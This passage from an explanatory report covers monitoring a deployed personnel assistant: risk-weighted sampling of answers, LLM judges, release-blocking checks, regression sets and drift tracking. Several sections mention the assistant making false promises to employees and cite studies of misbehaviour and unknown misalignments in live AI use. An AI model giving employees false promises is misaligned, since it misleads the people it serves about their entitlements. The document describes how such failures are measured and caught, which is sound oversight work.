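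Existing safety models give each image a risk score. The software then samples each image with a probability that depends on its views and its score. The simplest version multiplies the two. If two images each had 10,000 views and their scores were 0.9 and 0.1, the sample would be nine times as likely to include the riskier one.

As in importance sampling, the estimate undoes this preference by dividing each image's views by its chance of selection:

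share of views = sum of (views × violation ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (views ÷ chance of selection)

"Violation" is 1 if the image breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The risk score affects which images the system examines but does not determine whether they are violations. The software also stores each sampled image's views by country, part of the site and age of the content, so one sample can provide separate estimates for each.

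A language model that can read images labels the sample, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. Before a measurement goes live, the model has to do well enough on a set of expert-labelled examples. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's labels, and experts update the examples. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and that using the model cut the cost to less than a tenth.

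The system publishes a 95% interval every day. For alerts, it averages over seven days and notifies a staff member if the week-to-week change is large enough. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate under favourable assumptions.

In three policy areas, risk-weighted sampling found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as sampling by views alone with the same number of labels, but that does not make the estimates 6 to 11 times as precise. Dobi and colleagues show narrower intervals in a simulation, but they keep Pinterest's actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how well the intervals work in practice.

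### From shared images to generated answers

Many people see the same image, so Pinterest can label it once and count the label for all its views. The personnel assistant writes a new answer each time, and usually only one employee reads it, so each answer needs its own label even when two employees ask the same question. Labelling an answer also takes more work than labelling an image, because the marker needs the question, the employee's circumstances and the policy.

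Weighted selection does carry over. The personnel team already used a form of it in the pilot, when the specialists checked every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

The judge's labels still can't replace the specialists' in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction but prefer to leave it out of their main figure and monitor labelling errors separately. They also find that in many policy areas, unclear cases and changes in subject cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and extra labels don't reduce variation from those causes.

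The uncorrected number of flags can still serve as a warning. At a 1% failure rate, the pilot's judge flags about 754 answers a month. If the failure rate doubles, it flags about 908, which is a far larger rise than chance would normally produce. But if the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 4%, it would add 198 flags even with no increase in false promises. When the number of flags jumps, the specialists have to mark a sample to find out which rate has changed.

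Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured rate and reports from users. Complaints are probably an even worse guide to false promises, because an employee who has just received good news has no reason to complain.

### Checks that can block a release

The engineers will keep changing the assistant after launch, and each change can bring back old faults. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes automatic checks that run before each release. They combine measures such as task success, support from the sources, speed and cost into one score, but any policy breach blocks the release regardless of the score.

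To test the checks, Maiorano damaged the instructions of a system that routes support tickets. One version lacked key safety rules, and another had a bias in its routing. The checks blocked both versions on each of two sets of about 60 tickets. On customer-support tickets, the biased version's routing accuracy rose from 28% to 35% while its policy pass rate fell from 97% to 88%, so a team that looked only at routing would have released it.

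On the other set, the biased version's pass rate fell by only two percentage points, about one ticket, and the checks still blocked it. Checks that sensitive may also block harmless changes. With 60 answers, the checks can catch a badly broken version but not a rise in false promises from 1% to 2%.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, adds human review as a third option besides release and rejection. A version is released if it meets every threshold, rejected if it falls below 70% of any threshold, and reviewed otherwise. Over 38 test runs of a marketing assistant, the rule rejected two versions because too few of their answers cited evidence, and both would have passed without that measure.

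The personnel team can copy the three outcomes but should set its own thresholds. Maiorano's safety threshold is a 95% pass rate, which would allow 1,000 false promises a month.

| Result before release | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new version makes a false promise on a regression item that the current version passes in repeated runs | Block |
| The filter misses nearly all the false promises planted to test it | Block |
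| The share of questions declined rises by more than two percentage points | A specialist decides |
| None of these | Release to 5% of employees |

### Renewing the evaluation set

Every confirmed false promise from live use should go into the regression set. Some will come from the judge's flags and employees' complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond. A reply such as "that's not what my manager said" is worth reading, but employees who believe a false promise may never send one.

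The regression set will become harder as it grows, so its pass rates can't be compared from month to month. In Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant, the set grew from 59 cases to 133, some of them from real use, and the success rate fell as harder cases were added. The personnel team should instead estimate the failure rate from a fresh random sample of delivered answers. Marking 300 a month takes 15 hours. If a quarter's 900 answers include three bad ones, the upper bound is 0.86%, provided the team decided in advance to wait for the full quarter.

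The sampling should continue even when nobody has changed the software. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the instructions may explain part of that. They also suspect that recent traffic would have given better forecasts than traffic from the longer period they used.

After the first month, the team should compare the real questions with those it wrote before launch, by subject, wording, employee circumstances and the share of questions that no policy answers. If parental leave is 9% of the real questions instead of 5%, the team has to correct its weights, which raises the estimated failure rate from 0.98% to 1.44%.

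Questions that fit none of the original groups need a new group, and their share of the traffic shows how much the first set left out. The colleague who keeps the held-out set should draw its next questions from recent traffic before the developers read them. Questions about unusual circumstances can stay in the development set even if nobody asked them in the first month, since an employee with five months' service, for example, may not ask about parental leave until the spring.
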